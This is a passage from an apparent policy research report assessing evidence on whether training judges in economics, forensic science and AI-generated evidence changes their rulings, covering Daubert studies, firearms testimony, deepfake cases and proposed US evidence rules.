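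Researchers could also look at cases in which economics supports the agency. A standard textbook argument for regulation is that a factory polluting a river harms people who never agreed to it. Judges who had learned economics, and not just a dislike of agencies, should be more willing to uphold a well-designed rule against such pollution.

Price regulation offers a clearer benchmark than most court cases. Ash and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley of a finance course for utility regulators, the officials who decide what electricity or water companies may charge. After the course, the regulators set prices more in line with standard asset pricing theory, which relates the return investors should expect to the risk they take. Comparing their decisions with the theory is more informative than counting how often they side with the company. But if the course taught that theory,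 the result shows that the regulators learned it, and whether their prices were better depends on whether the theory is right.

### A randomised course in Pakistan

Neither American study could assign judges to training by lottery. Kayani and Shah (2026), in *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, did something close to this in Pakistan in December 2025. A judicial academy selected 200 trial judges at random from the province of Sindh, and about 180 attended an online course of about four hours over two days. The course covered basic concepts such as opportunity cost, efficiency and the time value of money. Because the academy chose the judges, the study avoids the problem of volunteers already keen on economics.

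All the judges first took a test of legal and economic reasoning, and 167 completed it. The researchers randomly divided those 167 judges into two groups. One group took a second test before the course, and the other took the same test after it. The second test was meant to measure "judicial rationality", or how clearly and deliberately a judge reasons. It had 11 multiple-choice questions, one of which the researchers later dropped as faulty.

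Judges who took the test after the course scored about 9 percentile points higher, after adjusting for their results on the first test. Kayani and Shah used three statistical models, which gave estimates of 9.4, 9.0 and 8.9 points. Only the first is significant at the 5% level, though the other two narrowly miss it. They report no significant causal effect in their introduction, but report one in at least one model in their conclusion. The three estimates are practically the same, and all are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a gain of about 18 points.

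Dropouts make the result less certain. In the group tested before the course, 15 of 81 judges did not complete the second test, compared with 26 of 86 in the group tested afterwards. If the judges who gave up were weaker or less interested, their absence would raise the second group's average even if the judges had learned nothing from the course. The second group also took the test on a later day, so some could have heard about the questions from colleagues.

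The test measured answers to questions right after a short course, not rulings, and nobody checked whether the gain lasted. A separate analysis of numerical skills, based on only four questions, found no clear improvement. In a policy brief, Kayani and Shah nevertheless recommend that all of Pakistan's judicial academies make economics a standard part of training. They also write that judges trained in economics achieved "improved outcome quality" in earlier research, which goes well beyond what either American study established.

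Even so, the design is good, and a larger trial could settle much more. If the true effect is about 9 points, a trial of this size would detect it only about half the time, while one with twice as many judges would detect it about four times in five. A larger trial could also compare course content by teaching some judges economic concepts and others how to question a statistical study, then giving both groups sound and unsound expert reports. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned Pakistani deputy ministers to training in how to infer cause and effect from data, then studied their beliefs and a policy decision about deworming children. Finding enough judges need not be an obstacle, since Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann, in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training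 and access to an AI assistant.

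## What else changed which evidence courts let in

Few evaluators can assign judges to a course by lottery, so most will have to compare rulings from before and after it, and many other things change over the same years. Suppose a judge took a forensic science course in 2008 and was stricter about firearms evidence by 2012. The course might be the reason, but so might a critical 2009 report from the National Academy of Sciences, or better-prepared defence lawyers. Scientific criticism seems to have changed rulings on firearms evidence more than new legal rules did, though mainly when lawyers raised it in court.

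### Federal civil courts after Daubert

Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill examined 399 federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999 for RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001). They found that judges looked at reliability more closely after Daubert and applied stricter standards, according to Cheng and Yoon's *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005). General acceptance, the old test, still played a critical part in the decisions. But judges write opinions on only some of their rulings, so a study of opinions may give a poor picture of the rest.

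The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, avoided that problem by asking judges about their most recent civil trial with an expert witness. Krafka and colleagues found that the share of judges who had limited or excluded some expert testimony in that trial rose from 25% in 1991 to 41% in 1998. About 300 judges answered each time, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The true rise may have been larger, because the surveys left out cases in which the judge had excluded every expert.

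The judges' reasons for excluding expert testimony had little to do with the Daubert factors. In 1998, those who had excluded testimony, in roughly 120 cases, most often said that it was irrelevant (47%), that the witness was unqualified (42%) or that the testimony would not help the jury or judge (40%). Only 18% said that the expert's principles and methods were unreliable, and fewer than 2% cited an untestable theory or a problem with the error rate. Hardly any of the state judges in Gatowski and colleagues' survey could explain those last two factors.

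Daubert may therefore have made judges more watchful without changing how they evaluated science. But a 1993 rule change also required parties in most federal civil cases to hand over a written report from each expert before trial. Of the judges who had experience with these reports, 58% said the reports helped them decide whether to admit testimony. The surveys can't separate the effect of the reports from that of Daubert.

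### Criminal appeals

Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, coded 693 criminal appeal decisions from 1988 to 1998 and found no clear change in how often trial judges admitted experts. The judges had admitted 75% of the experts in cases from before Daubert applied and 72% in later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the appeal opinions, the average discussion of Daubert grew from 37 words to 218, while discussion of general acceptance fell from 79 words to 12. Even after Daubert, the average opinion contained only about 3 words on falsifiability and 7 on error rates.

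This sample could easily hide a real change. Nearly all the appeals came from defendants, who challenge decisions to admit prosecution experts or exclude defence experts. That probably explains why trial judges in these cases had admitted 96% of prosecution experts and only 8% of defence experts. If Daubert had led judges to exclude more prosecution experts, most of those rulings would never have reached an appeal court, because they favoured the defendant.

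About a third of the experts in the study testified about police procedures, such as how officers recognise drug dealing, and Daubert was unlikely to affect this testimony much. Among scientific experts, the admission rate at trial fell from 66% to 50%. The drop narrowly misses statistical significance because there were only 136 of these experts, so a fairly large effect on scientific evidence is still possible.

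### Whether the wording of the test matters

Cheng and Yoon used defendants' choice of court, rather than judges' opinions, to test whether it matters if a state follows Frye or Daubert. Defendants can sometimes move a case from state court to federal court, where Daubert applies. If Daubert is stricter than Frye, defendants in Frye states gain more from moving than defendants in Daubert states, so they should move cases more often. Cheng and Yoon first compared Connecticut, a Daubert state, with a similar part of New York, a Frye state, and then extended the comparison to much of the country. They concluded that a state's choice between the two standards makes no practical difference.

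Daubert may still have had an effect by making judges everywhere more alert to bad science, including judges in states that rejected it. Comparing those states with the ones that adopted it would miss that effect. The method also measures what lawyers expect from judges, and lawyers may be wrong or prefer federal court for other reasons.

If judges' awareness of bad science matters more than the wording of the legal test, a course for judges might change rulings without any change in the law. Cheng and Yoon suggest that researchers pay more attention to how best to educate judges about scientific methods.

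### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

It is too early to say how much the 2023 amendment has changed. The most useful count, in *Patent damages* (2025) by the consulting firm CRA, covers only experts on damages in patent cases. Federal judges excluded or limited these experts in about 41% of decisions in 2022 and 2023 and 46% in 2024. With about 160 decisions a year, a 5-point rise could easily be chance, but the figures are also compatible with a true rise of 15 points. *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation* (Ta, Burns and Azih, 2025) compared rulings from 2022 and 2024 in the four most popular districts for patent cases. It found a "fairly limited effect", with most judges still leaving disputes between experts to the jury.

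Lawyers disagree about the effect of the amended Rule 702, largely according to whom they represent. Plaintiffs' lawyers hold that the substance of the rule has not changed (Trial Magazine, 2025). In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, prepared for a meeting of defence lawyers, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) count "arguably" ten federal circuits that now apply the rule as its drafters intended.

WLF (2025), an advocacy foundation, describes an Illinois judge who thought courts should disregard earlier decisions that had treated an expert's factual basis as a matter of weight rather than admissibility. It also describes a judge who still favoured admission because the regional appeal court had long told judges to do so. Such examples show that judges disagree, but not how often they now exclude experts.

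In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra recalls proposing a much stronger rule for forensic experts, which would have required empirical studies of a method's accuracy and evidence of the individual examiner's proficiency. The drafting committee rejected it. The amendment has still affected what some forensic experts may say. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a federal judge admitted a firearms examiner's testimony but, because of the amendment, required it to follow the Justice Department's approved wording.

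### Firearms evidence and the two scientific reports

Firearms examiners compare marks on a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene with those on one from a test shot. Some features, such as calibre, show only what type of gun was used. To identify one particular gun, the examiner must decide that the finer marks are in "sufficient agreement". The examiners' professional association defines this as enough agreement to make another source a "practical impossibility", but does not specify how many marks must match. Critics call the definition circular, because the examiner decides both what agrees and how much agreement is enough.

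*Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett, Tucker and Scurich, 2024) collects more than 300 American rulings on firearms comparison testimony, the earliest from the 1870s. For more than a decade after Daubert, judges kept admitting this testimony, sometimes without a hearing. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported that too few studies had been done to show how reliable the method was, and more than half of the rulings date from after that report. In 2016 President Obama's scientific advisers found only one properly designed study of the method's accuracy.

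The timing suggests that scientists' criticism did more than Daubert to make judges examine firearms evidence. The timing is not conclusive, because legal databases may contain a larger share of recent rulings than of old ones. The researchers are also not neutral, since one of them served as an expert in a leading case against this kind of testimony.

Judges responded to the criticism mainly by limiting what examiners could say. Defendants brought more than 80 challenges after the 2016 report, and almost all failed. But Garrett, Tucker and Scurich also found 37 rulings up to 2022 in which judges restricted the testimony. They describe only one judge who excluded all of it because of doubts about the method itself. The table gives examples, from the mildest limit to full exclusion.

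| What the judge let the examiner say | Example |
|---|---|
| The gun is the source, to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | *Monteiro*, Massachusetts, 2006 |
| The gun is "more likely than not" the source | *Glynn*, New York, 2008 |
| The marks are "consistent" or inconsistent with the gun | *Abruquah*, Maryland, 2023 |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" as the source | *Tibbs*, Washington DC, 2019 |
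| Only features that show the type of gun | *Adams*, Oregon, 2020 |
| Nothing | *Winfield*, Illinois, 2023 |

Exclusions changed almost not at all in these years, so an evaluator would have seen the large change only by also counting limits on testimony. Many of those limits may not have helped defendants. In an experiment with mock jurors, only the "cannot be excluded" wording affected conviction rates, while phrases such as "more likely than not" made no difference. *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Faigman, 2025) concludes that the Maryland wording doesn't work either.

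Judges still differ on what firearms examiners may say in testimony. In August 2025, a Maryland appeal court approved testimony that a gun could not be excluded as the source, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*, 2025). In October, Mealey's reported that a federal judge in Florida had let an examiner testify to a potential match in a murder trial.

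### What counts as an error

Some of the strongest criticism of firearms evidence relies on reasoning that a course could teach. In the one study that the president's advisers accepted, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases. When the cases came from different guns, the examiners wrongly declared a match in about 1% of 2,180 comparisons and answered "inconclusive" in another 34% (735). Counting every inconclusive answer as an error raises the error rate from about 1% to about 35%.

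Neither figure is satisfactory. An "inconclusive" answer does not falsely link anyone to a crime, but examiners who know they are being tested can keep their error rate low by giving that answer whenever a comparison is difficult, and they may be less cautious in real cases. The Oregon judge in *Adams* made this point without help from a defence expert.

Judges have paid less attention to a later study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, in which examiners were often inconsistent. When the same examiner saw the same items twice, the two conclusions differed 21% to 38% of the time, depending on the type of comparison. Two different examiners disagreed 32% to 69% of the time. Garrett, Tucker and Scurich think judges have overlooked these results because Daubert mentions error rates but not consistency. A course that taught only the Daubert factors could lead judges to overlook consistency too.

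### Challenges that lawyers never make

The scientific reports influenced judges partly through defence lawyers, who cited them and began calling research scientists to explain the weaknesses in the studies. No court had considered the problem of inconclusive answers until a defence expert raised it at a hearing in *Tibbs*. In another Washington case a year later, the defence called no expert to explain similar criticism, and the judge discounted it.

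If lawyers do not object, judges rarely step in. In 46% of the trials in Krafka and colleagues' 1998 survey, nobody disputed the admissibility of any expert. In only 3%, the judge raised an issue that the parties had not disputed. Many of the unchallenged experts were probably sound, but the survey can't show how many were unsound.

Failing to challenge expert evidence can be disastrous in a criminal case. An Alabama court sentenced Anthony Hinton to death after a state examiner concluded that six bullets came from a revolver found at his house. His lawyer had not hired a competent expert to contest that conclusion, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of this failure. Hinton later said that he had spent thirty years on death row.

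Training could help in such a case only if the judge asked about the science without waiting for an objection. Judges often don't get the chance, because most criminal cases never go to trial. A defendant may plead guilty partly because the firearms evidence looks strong, before any judge has examined it.

Better-funded defence lawyers could challenge more experts, and get more of them excluded, even if the judge screens evidence the same way as before. An evaluator therefore needs to record how many experts were challenged as well as how many were excluded. Training could also affect the number of challenges, since lawyers may be more willing to file one if they know the judge has studied forensic science.

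### The same expert before different judges

Judges' political outlook also seems to affect which experts they exclude. This is hard to study because liberal and conservative judges may hear different experts. *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* (2019) addressed this by studying a series of lawsuits in which the same plaintiffs' experts appeared repeatedly.

The study found that ideology played an important role in whether judges excluded an expert witness, after controlling for the law. It also controlled for differences between experts by giving each one a fixed effect, a statistical adjustment that removes whatever stays constant about that expert. For example, if ten judges rule on the same toxicologist, who gives much the same testimony each time, the quality of that testimony cannot explain why only some of them exclude it.

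Buchman (2007), in *The Effects of Ideology on Federal Trial Judges' Decisions*, likewise found that ideology helped predict rulings on scientific experts in federal tort cases from 1983 to 2003. Buchman found less support for the idea that Daubert had changed judges' willingness to admit such testimony. Neither study shows that judges ignore experts' quality. The 2019 study removes constant differences in quality between experts, so it can't show how much those differences matter.

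Both studies cover civil claims, so ideology may affect rulings differently when a prosecutor offers the expert. Evaluators should still account for ideology, because if a course on wrongful convictions attracts mostly liberal judges, its graduates may rule differently from their colleagues for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Comparing each judge's rulings before and after the course removes the effect of political views that stay the same, but not of views that the course itself changes, as Manne's economics course may have done.

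### Precedent as a brake

A judge can see a flaw in evidence and still admit it because other courts have done so. In *United States v. Green* (2005), a firearms examiner planned to testify that shell casings matched one gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world". Judge Gertner, of the federal court in Massachusetts, called that conclusion "extraordinary". The examiner admitted that he relied mainly on his subjective judgment and had no database to check it against. Gertner let him testify because she expected appeal courts to reject any other decision, but she barred the claim about every other gun. More scientific training would probably not have changed her ruling, because she already understood the problem.

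Precedent can also make weak evidence look well tested. In 2020 a federal judge in Michigan quoted an earlier ruling that firearms evidence clearly met the Daubert standard because no court had ever found it inadmissible. But the fact that many courts admitted the evidence doesn't show how often examiners are right. The firearms examiner who told Judge Rakoff that his error rate was zero made a similar mistake when he relied on convictions as proof.

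Trial judges may have more freedom than they think. Appeal courts can overturn rulings on whether to admit evidence only for abuse of discretion, so a carefully explained exclusion has a reasonable chance of surviving. Buchman found no evidence that the prospect of reversal affected rulings on experts in tort cases. In a 2019 firearms case, *United States v. Shipp*, a New York federal judge wrote that the court had to review scientists' criticism of the method thoroughly, even though earlier decisions had found it reliable. A course could teach judges which earlier decisions they must follow and which they need not.

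Precedent can also spread a change quickly. When Maryland's highest court limited firearms testimony in 2023, trial judges throughout the state had to follow the ruling regardless of their training, but judges in other states did not. AFTE's *Court Citations*, a list kept by the firearms examiners' association, includes a ruling in which an Ohio appeals court upheld firearms testimony and noted that the Maryland court had applied a different standard.

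### How much credit the course deserves

Training could strengthen several of these influences. Judges who understand inconclusive answers can follow a scientific report more easily and recognise when a lawyer makes a good challenge. They may also be more willing to question an expert when nobody objects. A course could therefore have a large effect where lawyers are well prepared and there is good research to cite, but very little effect elsewhere, and a course that failed in 2000 might have worked in 2017.

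These influences also make a before-and-after comparison misleading. If judges took a forensic course in 2015 and then limited firearms testimony more often, the advisers' 2016 report might explain much of the change. A difference-in-differences analysis would account for the report's influence by comparing the change among trained judges with the change among untrained judges.

The untrained judges need to work under the same rules as the trained judges and hear similar cases. If the trained judges were all in Maryland and the others were all in Ohio, the 2023 Maryland ruling could make the course look far more effective than it was. Comparing judges within one state would avoid that problem, but trained judges could then influence their untrained colleagues. If ten untrained judges follow one trained judge's persuasive ruling, the course has affected eleven judges, yet the gap between the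 two groups shrinks.

Recording who first pointed out the flaw in each case, and what the judge relied on, would help show whether the course worked. A rise in successful challenges might only mean that the lawyers had improved. It would be better evidence for the course if trained judges more often noticed flaws that the lawyers had missed.

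## Preparing judges for digital and AI-generated evidence

Judges who screen AI-generated evidence must decide whether a file, such as a video, is genuine and whether a conclusion reached by software is reliable. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a course makes judges better at either task. Court cases and research on people other than judges suggest that a course should spend most of its time on where files come from and how developers test their software. Teaching judges to recognise fakes by eye looks much less promising.

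*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) makes a similar distinction. AI-generated evidence is "acknowledged" if both sides agree that AI produced it, as when a program compares two works of art and reports how similar they are. It is "unacknowledged" if one side presents a recording as genuine and the other suspects that AI made it.

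In US federal courts, the legal test for authenticating a recording is also much easier to meet than Rule 702's test for an expert's conclusion. A judge who confused the two tests might admit a facial recognition match because a police officer had proved that the printout came from the program. That proof authenticates the printout, but it doesn't show how often the program picks the wrong person.

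### A fabricated witness in California

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case, plaintiffs without a lawyer asked the court to rule for them without a trial and submitted videos of supposed witnesses. Two of the videos were deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski's description of the woman in them, who spoke in a monotone, seemed "generally robotic" and had mouth movements that did not match her words.

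Kolakowski also compared the accents, gestures and pauses in the videos with those in another video the plaintiffs had submitted, which seemed to show the same witness in real life. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, recounts that her suspicion grew at a hearing in June 2025, when Maridol Mendones, one of the plaintiffs, said that some of the witnesses in the suspect material were dead or that she could not contact them.

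Judge Kolakowski also used the file's metadata, the information a device stores about how and when it made a recording. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the metadata for one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's AI features require iOS 18 and a much newer phone. Mendones tried to shift the blame for the video to the witness, but Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction in September 2025.

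Better software removes flaws like the stiff face and mismatched mouth. Comparing the video with a genuine one, asking who recorded it and checking the metadata would still help against a more convincing fake. None of these checks is conclusive. People can edit metadata, and Kolakowski reasoned from it only by "assuming the veracity of the metadata".

### The history of a file

Capra, the reporter to the federal evidence rules committee, has proposed a list of eight facts that could suggest fabrication, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, a gap in the record of who held the file, and contradictory independent evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that at most two of the eight describe anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest concern the file's records or the circumstances around it.

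Sometimes nobody asks about those circumstances in time. In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why. The details came out only when another court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. It isn't clear whether he used AI, but a course could use the case to show how fake evidence can lead to an indictment when nobody challenges it.

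Judges also need to know which traditional checks have become weaker. In *Matter of M.S.*, decided in February 2026, New York's highest court considered videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture in the videos matched the real room. The court ruled four to three that this match was not enough to authenticate the videos, because people who fabricate videos often start with real pictures of real places. The majority also noted the technical skill of a party who had held the videos.

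The dissenting judges objected that anyone could now block a genuine video by calling it a deepfake. Both sides were partly right, because a competent forger could match the furniture, but one party's technical skill is weak evidence that anything was forged.

### Genuine recordings that someone calls fake

Lawyers call this second danger the "liar's dividend" because genuine recordings become easier to deny as people learn more about deepfakes. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes defence lawyers who have begun to challenge recordings this way. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Nevada casino claimed that someone had inserted words into footage of his encounter with security staff. His main evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The police and the casino stated that the footage was in its original form,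 and the judge watched it and found no sign of alteration.

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidance for Canadian judges on claims that evidence is a deepfake. Judges are advised to decide these claims on the rest of the evidence, without accepting or dismissing them automatically. The paper cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims about police body-camera footage.

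In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a possible Rule 901(c) with two steps, set out in its May report. The party alleging a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item. If that party succeeded, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A witness's testimony that the item shows what happened would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a good fake can fool someone who was there.

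Under this draft, the plaintiff in *DeMissie* would probably have failed at the first step, and the casino would not have had to pay for an expert. But a defendant who cannot afford a forensic analyst might also fail there, even if the recording was fake. Judges would need to know which kinds of inexpensive evidence, such as a missing original file, can justify a closer look.

The committee has not adopted the draft, partly because judges rarely see such disputes. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 judges had faced a claim that a photograph, video or recording was a deepfake, and 10 of those had seen just one. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged, and it did not cover state courts.

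The judges' other answers are more useful for planning a course. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% would require some initial showing before looking into one. Asked what that showing should be, 42% of those who answered described some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit. Another 35% would accept an argument explaining the suspicion, and 3% would want an expert. Two judges could therefore treat the same claim quite differently. A course organiser could find out how much judges differ by giving them identical cases.

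Some specialists think courts already have the tools they need to deal with faked evidence. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, argued this in a 2020 article and again in a talk summarised by Starling Lab (2026). Many of the cases so far support that view, since judges used the existing rules to reject accusations of fakery that had no evidence behind them. The cases are less reassuring for a party that has good evidence of a fake, because the existing test for admitting evidence is so easy to pass that a judge could doubt a video and still have to let the jury see it.

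### Whether people can learn to spot fakes

Research on people other than judges suggests that a half-day course on recognising deepfakes would achieve little. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a 2024 review by Diel and colleagues, combined 56 studies and found that people were right about 55% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. In studies that gave people some help, such as training with feedback or support from an AI system, accuracy was about 65%.

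In 2025, Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute lesson on AI-generated faces, which pointed out flaws such as odd hair and the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary face recognition skills identified 31% of the fake faces without the lesson and 51% with it. The figures for "super-recognisers", people with exceptional memory for faces, were 41% and 64%. Even with the lesson, participants missed a third to a half of the fakes. The participants were not judges, and no published trial appears to have tested judges.

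The gains may also be short-lived, because developers keep fixing the flaws. At the rules committee's meeting in October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. A product director from Meta told the meeting, according to Brinsa, that people already cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic material. Both companies make such models and know them well. Anderson's remark is a prediction, but courses that depend on visible flaws would be risky even if she were partly wrong.

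Even a fairly skilled judge would make many mistakes if most challenged recordings were genuine. Suppose lawyers challenge 100 recordings and 10 of them are fake. A judge who recognises 64% of fakes and wrongly rejects 20% of genuine recordings would exclude about 6 fakes and 18 genuine recordings. An evaluator therefore has to test judges on genuine recordings as well as fake ones.

Detection software does not remove the problem, because its result is also machine-generated. A judge would still have to ask how often the software is wrong about recordings like the one in dispute.

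### When software supplies the conclusion

*State v. Puloka*, a triple murder case in Washington State, shows how AI enhancement can add a program's inferences to a genuine recording. The defence wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video of the shooting, sharpened with a commercial AI program from Topaz Labs. The issue was whether the added detail showed what had happened, rather than whether the video was a deepfake, since everyone knew that AI had produced the new version.

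The program fills in detail by predicting what a sharper picture would look like, so a blurred shape near someone's hand might become a clear object that was never there. The defence could point out that the program is widely used in film-making, where a picture has to look good but need not be accurate enough for a court. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that this did not persuade the judge because Washington follows the Frye standard, and the judge decided that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the program.

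The judge excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that he found it unreliable and too likely to cause a long dispute about a process that nobody had peer reviewed. One trial judge's ruling on one program does not settle how courts should treat a program that researchers have tested properly.

DNA-mixture software is a harder case because researchers have tested it extensively. In *Gissantaner*, the trial judge and the appeal court considered the same STRmix result but disagreed about whether the software was reliable enough. The DNA on the gun came from three people, and the prosecution said the defendant was the one who had contributed only about 7% of it. In 2016, President Obama's scientific advisers had accepted such programs for three-person mixtures only if the smallest contributor supplied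 at least 20% of the DNA. Tests published after that helped the prosecution on appeal.

The appeal court's figure of 99.1% for correct exclusions means the program would fail to exclude about 9 non-contributors in every 1,000. But a person who is not excluded can have a likelihood ratio of 3 or of 49 million, and the 99.1% figure does not show how often each occurs. If the program's numbers are right, at most one non-contributor in 49 million should have a ratio as high as the defendant's. A test with a few thousand comparisons could expose a badly wrong program, but it could not directly confirm a rate that low.

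### Questions to ask about the software

The rules committee has drafted a note listing what a judge should consider before admitting an AI system's conclusion. The table restates the note's main points as questions and adds one about error rates, with DNA-mixture software as the example.

| Question for the party offering the result | What it means for a DNA mixture |
|---|---|
| Does the data behind the system suit this case? | Do the DNA frequencies come from a population that fits the possible contributors? |
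| Has anyone validated it in similar circumstances? | Did the tests include mixtures of this many people, with this little DNA from one of them? |
| How often is it wrong in cases like this one? | How often does a non-contributor get a ratio this high? |
| What records does it keep, and can someone reproduce the result? | If the laboratory runs the analysis again, how much does the ratio change? |
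| Have people independent of the developer tested it? | Who did the studies, and could critics get a licence to use the program? |
| Does the other side know enough to challenge it? | Has the defence received the settings, the data and the validation results? |

The first question matters most for systems that learn from examples. A facial recognition program trained mainly on one ethnic group may make more mistakes with others, and a low overall error rate could hide this. STRmix does not learn from examples in that way, but it relies on data about how common different DNA types are.

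Courts disagree about how much of a program the opposing party must be allowed to examine. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court allowed a defendant's experts to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a rival to STRmix, under an order protecting the company's trade secrets. Code can reveal programming errors, but it rarely shows how accurate a program is in practice. For many systems that learn from examples, the code would reveal very little, and access to the system for testing would be more useful.

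The draft note advises judges to reject an AI system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. Judges could still admit the result if an expert explains how the developer trained the system and shows through validation studies that it rarely makes mistakes. This seems right. People accept many medicines because trials show that they work, even when the mechanism is uncertain. But the trials have to include patients like the one being treated, and validation studies have to include cases like the one before the court.

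### Presuming that the computer works

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement as too burdensome. Courts then presumed, with disastrous results, that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, sometimes wrongly showed that money was missing from branches. More than 900 people who ran or worked in branches were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked the court to stop her trial because the Post Office had not disclosed enough about the system. The judge refused, and she went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls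 in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

The presumption was one cause, and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults was another. Each made the other more harmful, because defendants needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, and the Post Office and its supplier held that evidence. A judge who had learned to ask for a system's error records and the number of complaints from other users would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

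Reform has been slow. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it. Requiring proof that every computer works would be expensive and mostly pointless, because almost all evidence now passes through one. The difficulty is deciding which systems deserve more scrutiny, a problem American rule-makers have also faced.

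### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition search and present the match in court without knowing how the program works. The rules committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close that gap. The version it published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet them. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

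The public could comment until 16 February 2026, according to Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom*. The Justice Department opposed the proposal, arguing that "machine-generated" could cover hospital heart monitors, car data recorders and much else that courts admit without difficulty. Lawyers might then have to find experts on how these trusted devices work.

The department also saw a timing problem. A party that hired an expert in advance would fall under Rule 702, which would make the new rule pointless. Without an expert, a party might face a challenge after the deadline for naming one, when it could no longer respond. The department added that if a crime laboratory lost a single challenge to one of its tools, future defendants everywhere would cite that ruling.

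On validation, the department called general testing by outsiders "meaningless" for forensic software because each laboratory has its own equipment, staff and conditions. A judge should ask for both outside testing and testing by the laboratory. The laboratory needs to test a program under its own conditions, but if it tests only its own work, it may miss a mistake in the program's design, and outsiders have less reason to want the program to pass.

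Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defender service in Idaho, disagreed that the problem was hypothetical. She told the committee that police witnesses were already presenting software's conclusions without being able to explain them. She also said that trial judges often ruled on such evidence without a written opinion, so the shortage of reported cases proved little. Her argument is plausible, although she represents defendants and gave no figures. The English courts' experience with Horizon also supports it, because they relied on the system for years before its faults were widely known.

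The other comments did not split neatly between prosecutors and defenders. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the group endorsed the rule because AI's conclusions often serve the same purpose as expert testimony. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that it would let in more unreliable evidence. That could happen, for example, if parties read the rule as permission to replace an expert, whom the other side can cross-examine, with a machine.

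The committee rewrote the rule in response. The May 2026 version covers only artificial intelligence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. These changes address several objections, but the definition of AI is still very broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, which could include some fairly ordinary software.

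On 7 May the committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until it had consulted technical experts. The consultation took place in Boston on 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes its purpose as deciding whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. The consultation did not produce a new rule, and by early November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

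A course should therefore not present either draft as law. The questions in the draft note are still worth teaching, because a judge can ask nearly all of them under Rule 702 when an expert relies on AI. When no expert testifies, the judge first has to decide whether the evidence amounts to expert opinion. A course could have judges practice that decision on examples ranging from a thermometer reading to a facial recognition match.

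### What judges know and what courses offer them

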